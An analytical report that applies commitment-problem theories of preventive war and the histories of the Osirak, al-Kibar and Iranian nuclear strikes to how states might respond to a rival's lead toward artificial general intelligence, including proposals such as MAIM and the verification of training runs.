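# Preventive Strikes on Nuclear Programs as an Analogy for Rivals' Responses to an AGI Lead

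## Why a rival's future strength can be a reason to attack now

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from growing stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. The best-known modern targets are nuclear programs. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb, and other states have sabotaged or considered bombing nuclear programs they feared. Writers on AI strategy have drawn on these episodes because they expect a similar fear over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A state would have an AGI lead if it had AGI, or was visibly about to have it, before its rivals. The rivals would then have to decide whether to wait, bargain or attack.

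Nobody has seen how states respond to a rival's AGI lead, so the record of preventive strikes on nuclear programs is the nearest thing to evidence. Whether that record applies to AGI depends on why a state would attack a rival over strength the rival does not yet have. Political scientists have a fairly precise explanation for such attacks.

### The commitment problem

The account starts from a puzzle in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is destructive, before any war there should be some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. A theory of war between rational states has to explain why they fail to agree on it. Fearon found two explanations that hold up. States may have good reason to hide or bluff about their real strength or resolve. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but one cannot be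 trusted to keep it once it is stronger.

Fearon classed preventive war as a commitment problem. In older accounts, the declining state attacks because it expects its rival to attack later. In Fearon's account, it need not expect an attack. It fears "the peace it will have to accept" after the rival has grown. His main example is Germany and Austria before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise never to push too hard in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would be able to push and Austria would have to give way. Fearon claims that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

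Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several kinds of war share this mechanism and that a large, rapid power shift drives it. A power shift here is a change in how well each side would do in a war, written as the fall in the declining state's chance of winning from p to p′.

A preemptive attack differs from a preventive one, though people often use the words interchangeably. A state attacks preemptively because it believes its rival is about to attack. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight it out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to. The danger comes from the advantage of shooting first and would exist even if neither man ever got stronger. The distinction also matters legally, since preemptive war may be lawful but preventive war usually is not. The attack on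 Osirak was preventive, and so would be an attack on a rival's data centers to keep it from reaching AGI.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner keeps both prizes. The declining state's chance of winning a war is p = 0.7 today but only p′ = 0.3 tomorrow. War reduces its payoff by 0.1 on either day.

War today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state. Under peace, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will be stronger and will offer just enough to keep the declining state from fighting, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2, so the declining state attacks.

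Both states would have done better than war with a split that gave the declining state 1 today and 0.35 tomorrow. The declining state would get 1.35 in total, and the rising state would get 0.65, compared with less than 0.6 from fighting today. The commitment problem is that tomorrow the rising state can hold its rival to 0.2, and nobody can make it hand over the other 0.15.

Changing the numbers shows how much hangs on them:

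| Case | War today | Best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p′ = 0.3, war costs 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | war |
| Smaller shift: p′ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | deal |
| War today costs 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | deal |

The 0.2 also depends on Fearon's assumption that the rising state sets tomorrow's terms. Powell lets the declining state make the offers. It would then offer its rival only what the rival could win by fighting, which is 0.7 minus the rival's war costs, and keep slightly more than 0.3. Peace would be worth slightly more than 1.3, and war would no longer follow from these numbers. It would follow again if the decline were steeper. If p′ = 0.1 and war also costs the rival 0.1, peace is worth 1.2 even on Powell's assumption.

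Powell's own model has infinitely many periods, and war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If power shifts in one step and the shift lasts, very patient states fight when one side's chance of winning would fall by more than d/(1 − d). When war destroys a tenth of the stakes, a fall of 0.12 is enough. When war destroys half, the threshold is 1, so no shift is large enough. This second case matters a good deal once both sides have nuclear weapons.

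### From a war to a strike

Bombing a reactor is a much smaller act than the war in the example. The attacker does not hope to win the prize, only to go on bargaining from its present strength. Say that a strike keeps the old balance with chance q, and costs the attacker k, counting retaliation and diplomatic damage. If it works, the attacker faces tomorrow with a 0.7 chance of winning instead of 0.3. The expected gain is q × (p − p′), and so a strike tempts only if

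q × (p − p′) > k.

With the numbers above and q = 0.5, the left side is 0.2. At a cost of 0.05 the strike comes out 0.15 ahead.

Even then, the rival can avert the strike by conceding an extra 0.15 today. This requires no promise about the future, and the rival should prefer it to a strike, in which it would lose 0.2 on average and suffer the damage as well. Concessions work less well when the shift in power lasts. If the new balance would hold for ten periods, and a successful strike would preserve the old one for all ten, the attacker's gain from striking grows to 10 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.95 (ignoring any discount on the future), but the rival can offer at most the whole of today's prize, which is 1. A strike that only delays the program preserves the old balance for fewer periods, so a smaller concession can avert it.

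Fearon points out that a rising state can also have good reason to limit its own new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. For this to work, the other side has to be able to see that it has done so.

All of this assumes the attacker knows the shift is coming. If it believes the shift will happen only with probability r, the left side of the condition shrinks to r × q × (p − p′). Doubt can therefore prevent war, and the modeling paper *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that standard commitment-problem models predict too much war because their states foresee power shifts perfectly. States that have to estimate a shift from past and present capabilities still sometimes fight over it, but less often.

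Each part of the condition gives a question to ask about a real case:

1. How large and fast was the feared shift? This is p − p′, and also its speed, because a slow shift lets the two sides adjust their terms a little at a time.
2. How sure was the attacker of it? This is r.
3. Would a strike stop it? This is q, together with how long the old balance would then last.
4. What would a strike cost? This is k.
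5. Was a checkable deal available, either a payment now or a limit on the program that the other side could inspect?

### Visible and hidden programs

In the models so far, power shifts on its own, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state chooses whether to make. That choice changes the result. If the investment is perfectly visible and a rival would gain more than it lost by striking, a state considering arming knows that it would pay for a program and then lose it to bombs, so it does not start. The threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and no war occurs.

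This breaks down when a state can arm in secret. A state that expects to go undetected may try to finish a weapon before its rival can respond. Knowing this, the rival may strike without conclusive evidence that a program exists. With the numbers used above (a loss of 0.05 from striking against a possible gain of 0.2), a strike is worthwhile if the attacker puts the chance of a secret program above one in four. At that threshold, three out of four strikes would hit a state that was not arming. More effective weapons lower the threshold, which would fall to one in eight if the strike were certain to succeed.

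In this model, preventive war comes mainly from uncertainty, while in *Peaceful Uncertainty* uncertainty discourages war. The two results are more compatible than they seem. A rival has less reason to strike when it is unsure of the threat than when it is certain of it. But a rival that can inspect the program may see that it has nothing to fear, while one that cannot will always have some suspicion.

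For AI, the first half of the result suggests that an openly visible bid for AGI might never start if rivals could credibly threaten to wreck it. That is the hope behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security at the main projects would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough that rival governments could still watch each other's progress and interfere with it.

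Hidden projects are the main worry, and AI projects are partly hidden by nature. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a secret project is unlikely to stay secret, because rivals can monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and the movements of researchers. That seems right about a project's existence, but it is much less clear that an outsider could tell how good its models are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that even open assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government could therefore know the size of every data center its rival owns and still have to guess at p′.

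Debs and Monteiro's account of deterrence is also harder to apply to AI. In their account, deterrence works because a state that drops its military investment loses only the weapon. A state that gave up frontier AI would also lose the technology's economic value, which may be large, so deterring it would take a correspondingly larger threat.

### The argument applied to AGI

Katzke and Futerman give the fullest version of the preventive-war argument as applied to AI. They write about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, and they use "preemptive" for what this report calls "preventive." People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume it would bring military dominance. Katzke and Futerman adopt that premise without arguing for it, and ask what else would follow if it were true.

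The first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage only under two conditions. The leap in military capability must be very rapid, since rivals could match a gradual one or interfere with it early. The technology must also undermine nuclear deterrence, since otherwise a weaker state could still threaten unacceptable damage. In the terms of the worked example, p′ quickly falls close to zero and stays there. A nuclear-armed rival would then have reason to treat the superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and to attack data centers and chip factories before the project finished. A full-scale attack would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think the rival might judge that it could launch a limited one, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, without setting off a full-scale war.

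They see three ways the leader could avoid a preventive attack, and find none reassuring. The leader might keep its progress secret, which they doubt. Rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence means, in which case the leader has nobody to race against. Or rivals might hold off because they expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Rivals will also keep pace if they can steal the leader's work, and will have more reason to attack if they cannot.

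Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, and they found two obstacles. First, a state with such an advantage might gain so much by breaking its word that the usual penalties, such as losing reputation or money, would not deter it. An aggressive government could therefore act restrained at first and renege later. Second, intentions can change: leaders leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can get it. This second obstacle goes beyond Fearon's model, in which the promise fails even though everyone's motives are fixed and known.

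Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic cases. A rival will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to crush others. The rival may also expect to catch up later. Partial reassurance could then be enough to keep it from attacking.

Researchers disagree about whether the two sides could verify a deal. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be clearly distinguishable from civilian AI, which would make verification feasible. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled, and often so alike in function, that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman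 and Volpe's view looks more plausible for AI as companies build it now, though Katzke and Futerman's might hold for a separate, state-run project like the Manhattan Project.

### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

In a chapter in the same volume, Fearon disputes the premise that the shift would be large. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but no great power can safely invade it. AGI would remove that protection only if it made possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy completely or a nearly perfect defense.

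Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons all at once. That would take thousands of uncertain steps that cannot be rehearsed under real conditions, and the defender can keep adding decoys. Cyberattacks on command systems would have to get past air gaps (physical separation from outside networks), and their effects would probably be temporary. No missile shield can stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Only something like mass mind control would overcome all these obstacles, and Fearon regards that as fanciful. Economic growth does not help the leader much either, because wealth no longer enables a country to conquer a nuclear state.

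If that is right, p′ stays close to p wherever survival is at stake, and the left side of the strike condition is small. Fearon's own 1995 article complicates this, because the declining state there fears worse terms rather than conquest. The 2025 chapter argues that a nuclear state can resist coercion on vital matters by threatening to raise the nuclear risk. But it concedes that AGI could help its owner seize "marginal territory" and, if a revisionist power had it first, could make a Chinese attempt on Taiwan easier. Some shift therefore remains, though it is hard to see a government risking a strike on a nuclear power over that alone.

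Some of Fearon's critics doubt that a weaker state could adopt his countermeasures in time. AI Frontiers' June 2026 article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then quickly build the means for a disarming strike, while the laggard struggled to build countermeasures. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* holds that a nuclear deterrent only gives a state time, and that a state without comparable AI cannot use that time fast enough. This objection is serious because Fearon does assume that the weaker side has time to adopt his countermeasures. But some of them (decoys, hidden bombs, better air gaps) don't need a large industrial base, and the leader also has to build factories and train forces before it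 can turn its ideas into weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours in 2026, expect deterrence to survive, but say that if AI did erode it, the leader could dominate its adversaries.

The best answer to Fearon accepts the engineering argument but points out that a government decides whether to strike based on the p′ it expects, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller argues in the volume edited at RAND and Perry World House that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it is or what it can do. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Governments have no way to test in advance whether the winner of the AGI race will dominate, and prominent people in the field keep telling them it will.

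This answer explains why a state might want to strike, but it doesn't reduce k, the harm the state would suffer by striking. A state that expects its deterrent to fail in three years still faces the leader's deterrent today, so k is high when it would have to strike. Patell and Guest think that a government convinced its country's survival was at stake might accept even the risk of nuclear war. They also report that specialists disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, consider it most likely, and RAND's Zachary Burdette and colleagues consider it least likely.

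## Israel's strikes on the reactors at Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007, each before it could start operating. Both raids destroyed their targets without Israeli losses, and neither led to a war. Afterward, Iraq set up a secret weapons program, while Syria never rebuilt.

### What Osirak could do

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France offered a 70-megawatt research reactor instead, and Iraq accepted. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon, which gave Israel grounds for suspicion.

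A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs spare neutrons. Osirak would have had few of these, though Iraq could have raised the output by packing extra uranium around the core. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, collected estimates of how much plutonium it could make in a year: about 1 kilogram according to the CIA, 2 according to Iraqi scientists, 4 according to the French and 8 according to the Israelis. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Iraq could have had enough for a bomb in under eight months by Israel's estimate, or in five years by the CIA's. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years most likely.

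All these figures assume that nobody noticed. French technicians were to work at the site until 1989, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit every two to four weeks. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, and France could have withheld the next shipment. Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq had shut the IAEA out for a few months in 1980, after Iranian aircraft bombed the site. But some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

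### Israel's decision

The fuel offered the best chance for a deal. France had agreed to supply weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 percent. In the late 1970s it developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only 7 percent, which could run the reactor but not serve as the core of a bomb. Iraq refused it. Caramel was not yet on the market, so France kept to the original terms and shipped about 12 kilograms of the weapons-grade fuel in 1980.

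Israel wanted France to cancel the sale. Bennett Ramberg, in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, describes how Israel pressed the French government in private, leaked warnings to the press, and then turned to sabotage and assassination. In April 1979, explosions damaged the reactor core in a warehouse on the French coast. Three scientists working on the project died, but the project continued.

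Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed an attack to the security cabinet in October 1980. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence, among others, doubted that Iraq could build a bomb and warned of the political damage. Begin answered that there would be no second Holocaust, and prevailed. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq’s Osirak 1981* (2021), a reprint of a briefing by the US National Security Archive, reports that France had told Washington about secret technical measures to make the fuel harder to use in a weapon. It is unclear whether France also told Israel, so the cabinet may have lacked this important information.

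On June 7, 1981, eight F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Begin wanted to strike before the reactor started up because bombing it later might have released radiation. He told the public that Israel would "not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" to use against it, a policy now called the Begin doctrine (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability*, 2025).

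The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487, which also recognized Iraq's right to compensation and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The United States held back deliveries of F-16s to Israel. But according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, the Reagan administration began to soften within a week and resumed deliveries a few months later. Iraq was fighting Iran and did not retaliate. Begin's party won an election three weeks after the raid.

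### Did the Osirak raid work?

For years many Western officials thought the Osirak raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that it had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes Bill Clinton calling it "a really good thing" in retrospect. The argument is that Iraq lost its reactor and had no bomb when it went to war with an American-led coalition in 1991.

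Reiter regards Jeremy Tamsett's 2004 article as the best version of the case that the raid worked. Tamsett argued that without a reactor, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved too hard. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even Israel's estimate. More importantly, by 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not worked out how to design a bomb. For example, they lacked working explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the core. These design problems would have held up a plutonium bomb as well, so the absence of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the raid worked.

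Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These figures are unreliable because they come from two former Iraqi scientists, Jafar Dhia Jafar and Khidhir Hamza, and several people who knew the program have accused Hamza of exaggerating. There is better evidence that the program did grow. Saddam had imprisoned Jafar in 1979. After the raid, Saddam released Jafar, told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel, and put him to work on a secret bomb program that he eventually ran. Iraq stayed in the treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

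Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) goes further and finds that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist." Before the raid, Iraq had ambitions but no organization, staff or budget for building a bomb. If so, Reiter's 400 scientists can't have been a weapons team, and his figures compare a general nuclear program with a weapons program. Braut-Hegghammer acknowledges that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later.

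Saddam lost the program because he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Coalition bombing in 1991 missed much of it because planners did not know where all of it was, and UN inspectors found and dismantled the rest. Jafar had expected to have enough enriched uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

The critics are probably right that the raid made Iraq try harder to build a bomb. It is less certain that the raid brought Iraq closer to having one, because Saddam already wanted a bomb and might have set up a serious program anyway. Reiter thinks he would probably have done so later. In an August 1981 assessment quoted in The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the State Department called the setback temporary and warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a weapon.

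### Al-Kibar

There was much less room for an innocent explanation of al-Kibar than of Osirak. In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. They showed a gas-graphite reactor, the type France had refused to sell Iraq, modeled on the one at Yongbyon that makes North Korea's plutonium. Another photograph showed a manager from Yongbyon with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Syria had not declared the site, so it had no inspectors.

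Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. The CIA was highly confident that the building was a reactor, but it had found no plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, so it had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Bush wrote in his memoir *Decision Points* that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state on that basis. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, keeping force in reserve. Olmert feared that Syria would use the time to start the reactor, after which bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on September 6, 2007.

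Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018. Its planners thought Bashar al-Assad would be less likely to retaliate if Israel did not humiliate him in public. Assad went along with the secrecy. Syria said the aircraft had hit an unused military building, cleared away the wreckage and put up a new structure on the site. Israel's silence may not have been decisive, since Syria was far weaker and had other reasons to avoid a war, but it made it easier for Assad not to retaliate.

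IAEA inspectors visited al-Kibar once, in 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

Ramberg thinks the bombing ended Syria's effort because Syria lacked the scientists to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer makes a similar point in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). A state that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive, and foreign suppliers may stay away, whereas one that has mastered the technology can replace what it lost and has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. Syria fits this pattern, but Assad also had little chance to try again. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State took the area around the site in 2014.

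### What famous cases leave out

Osirak and al-Kibar are famous partly because they were unusually good targets. Each was a single building above ground, not yet running, in a country poorly placed to hit back. Governments tend to attack when they expect to succeed with little harm to themselves. This can make strikes look more effective than they would be against most programs. If a strike had an 80 percent chance of stopping each of two feared programs and a 20 percent chance of stopping each of eight others, the average would be 32 percent. But if governments struck only the two easy ones, observers would see attacks work 80 percent of the time.

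The same problem affects predictions of whether a state will attack at all. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds such attacks relatively rare. A list of raids leaves out the programs that rivals feared but did not attack. It also omits any program that a government never began because it expected an attack, as Debs and Monteiro's model would predict.

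A 2010 statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps dealt with part of this problem by counting attacks that governments seriously considered between 1941 and 2000 as well as those they carried out. They found that a state was more likely to attack a rival's nuclear program, or consider attacking it, if the two had fought before, if the rival was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged sharply. The targets in the study did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it is a poor guide to how China and the United States, which both do, might treat each other's AGI projects.

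In 2011 the same two scholars studied 16 raids from 1942 to 2007 to see whether attacks delay the bomb. Peacetime raids caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important facilities were. The peacetime result rests on very few cases, including Osirak and al-Kibar. The raids that worked came well before any bomb was near, when an attacker has the weakest legal case and usually the weakest evidence. With AI, striking early could mean bombing a data center before anyone knows whether the models trained there will lead to AGI.

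### The five questions

The answers for the two strikes differ most on certainty and on what a strike could achieve.

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| How large and fast was the feared shift? | Begin feared national destruction; estimates of the time to a bomb ran from months to decades | A hostile neighbor with a plutonium reactor close to start-up |
| How sure was the attacker? | Begin was sure; his intelligence chief was not | Sure of the reactor; the CIA doubted a weapons program |
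| Would a strike stop it? | It destroyed the reactor, but a secret program followed | It destroyed the reactor, and Syria never rebuilt |
| What would a strike cost? | Condemnation and a brief delay in jet deliveries | Very little |
| Was a checkable deal available? | Partly: inspectors, French staff and low-enriched fuel | Not on offer from Syria; Israel did not wait for Bush's plan |

The Osirak case suggests that a strike can be worthwhile despite considerable doubt if it does the attacker little harm. Under the strike condition, Begin could expect a net gain despite doubts about both the threat and the raid's effect, because he thought the potential loss was enormous and the raid did Israel so little harm.

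He also gave up on a deal that may have been within reach. François Mitterrand, who favored tighter nuclear export controls, had become president of France a few weeks before the raid. By the end of the year, France had decided to supply only low-enriched fuel to any rebuilt reactor. Some experts credit the raid for that decision, but Reiter found no solid evidence for this.

### Reactors and data centers

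*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, introduced MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites past sabotage of nuclear programs in Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedent. How well a threat of sabotage would work depends on whether an AI project has a part that, like a reactor, is easy to find and destroy and slow to replace.

For now, an AGI project offers a roughly similar target to a reactor in its largest data centers, which are expensive and visible from space and use a lot of electricity. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that computing power for AI is very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage. The owner could move to hardened underground sites or spread training over many places, but Delaney expects that to take a lot of time, effort and money, and a rival might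 catch up in the meantime.

Spreading a project across several sites protects it only if it has enough spare capacity to continue after losing some of them. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of knocking out each site, independently of the others. If the project can continue at any one surviving site, the chance of stopping it falls from 90 percent with one site to about 35 percent with ten. But if a training run needs all ten sites at once, losing any of them interrupts it, so spreading out makes the project easier to disrupt.

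Trained AI models pose a bigger problem for an attacker than the reactors did. Israel struck before either reactor had run, so neither had produced any plutonium. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its owner can copy them in advance to any number of places. Bombing the data center where the model was trained would not destroy those copies. A strike late in the race would still slow the leader down, because running a model at scale takes a great many chips and training the next one takes more.

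The leader's researchers would survive too, and they would remember what worked. A leading AI country would therefore resemble Iraq after 1981, which had the scientists to start again, more than it would resemble Syria. Advanced chip factories may be a closer match for a reactor, since they are few and take years to build. But rivals often depend on the same factories, so an attacker could damage its own AI program as well.

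A strike on an AI project would also be hard to time. Begin could treat the loading of fuel into the reactor as a deadline. Delaney argues that AI has no comparable red line, because capabilities and computing power grow in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. He adds that a rival could still deter the leader without specifying an exact limit, and could start with cyberattacks to show that it was serious.

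Cyberattacks would preserve some of the deniability that helped after al-Kibar. A government could explain a failed training run as a technical fault, but it could hardly do that with a bombed data center near an American city. But deterrence needs publicity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. An attack that its victim can pass off as an accident is less likely to start a war but also does less to warn others.

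Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgment, and he admits that the steps affect one another. Six months is short compared with the delays of years debated in the case of Osirak, though it might be enough if the rival were close behind.

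### Seeing how far a rival has got

Analysts knew Osirak's design and power, and the country that built it had staff on site, yet analysts' estimates of how much plutonium it could make differed by a factor of eight. Judging a rival's AI from outside is harder still. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better chips and algorithms will make any deterrence regime temporary. Such progress would also let a project do more with less computing power, so outsiders could learn less and less from counting data centers.

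Spies could fill some of the gap. Delaney doubts that American projects are secure enough to keep China from following their technical progress. He is less sure that China would draw the right conclusions from what it learned, since many influential people there are skeptical that current methods lead to superintelligence.

Inspections might do better. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. Data centers would keep tamper-evident records, and chips could use cryptography to prove how their owners had used them without revealing training details. A joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

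Daley shares Vaynman and Volpe's worry that inspections would expose secrets, and finds a precedent in the nuclear test ban. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so a full ban needed inspections, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley argues that better AI makes the dilemma worse because, although it helps inspectors catch cheating, it also lets them infer more secrets from what they see.

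Daley limits the proposal to a world in which neither side expects a small lead to last, so both would gain from early warning. If a lead could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to let inspectors in just when its rivals would most want to know how close it was. Iraq had accepted inspectors at Osirak as a condition of getting the reactor from France. A country that builds its own AI needs no supplier, so its rivals would have to offer something else in return for access.

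## Iran: sabotage, bombing and what followed

Iraq and Syria each lost a reactor to a single raid. Iran put most of its effort into enriching uranium, in plants that it could repair, copy and bury. Its opponents have attacked the program repeatedly since the late 2000s, first with malware and later with bombs. For a few years in between, they relied on an agreement with inspections. Advocates of MAIM have compared their proposal to the American campaign against Iran's program, so that campaign is a good test of their claims.

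An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, fuel for power reactors usually contains 3 to 5 percent, and weapons uranium contains about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and weapons uranium, so a state can come close to a bomb without openly deciding to build one.

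### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted making it, but David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that they built it together. According to Sanger, American officials wanted to slow enrichment and to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb the plant.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that analyzes inspection data, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz. But the plant produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Fewer than half of the installed machines were enriching uranium at the start of 2010, so Iran had ample spare capacity to make up the loss.

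Officials claimed a much longer delay. Meir Dagan, the departing head of Israel's Mossad, said in January 2011 that technical troubles and other measures would keep Iran from a bomb until at least 2015. Sanger reported an internal American estimate of 18 months to two years. Two researchers were more skeptical in 2013. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, found that the malware slowed enrichment only temporarily. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact circumstantial and thought the attack might have benefited Iran on balance.

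The production figures support the skeptics' view. The officials could still be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, but nobody can observe that. Stuxnet may have done better at its second aim, preventing Israeli bombing. Israel did not bomb Iran in those years, although it had other reasons to hold back, including American opposition. Stuxnet also required so little of its makers that a short delay was enough to justify it.

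Lindsay also argued that such an operation takes the resources of a strong state, and that cyberattacks appeal most when an open attack would be too dangerous. Both points apply to a contest between great powers over AI.

### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and agreed not to enrich above 3.67 percent for 15 years. It also let inspectors monitor the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

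This eased the commitment problem because nobody had to trust Iran's intentions. If Iran broke the limits, inspectors would probably notice within weeks, and its rivals would have most of a year to respond before the balance of power changed much. But the agreement did not rule out a later shift. Some of the main limits expired after ten years and others after fifteen, and Israel's government objected that a richer Iran could then expand its nuclear program freely.

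The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran to be keeping the limits. Verifying Iran's compliance was therefore not enough to keep the United States in the deal. In Fearon's model, the rising state is the one that cannot be trusted later, but here the stronger state left because a new president disliked his predecessor's bargain. Patell and Guest's worry that leaders leave office therefore applies to both parties to a deal.

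Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. In April 2021, two days after sabotage cut the power at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent. It may have planned to do so anyway, but the sabotage at least gave it an occasion. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, reported that the program was advancing rapidly and that inspectors were losing the ability to detect diversion to secret sites. In the same series, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) found that Iran's capacity to make weapons-grade uranium was still growing.

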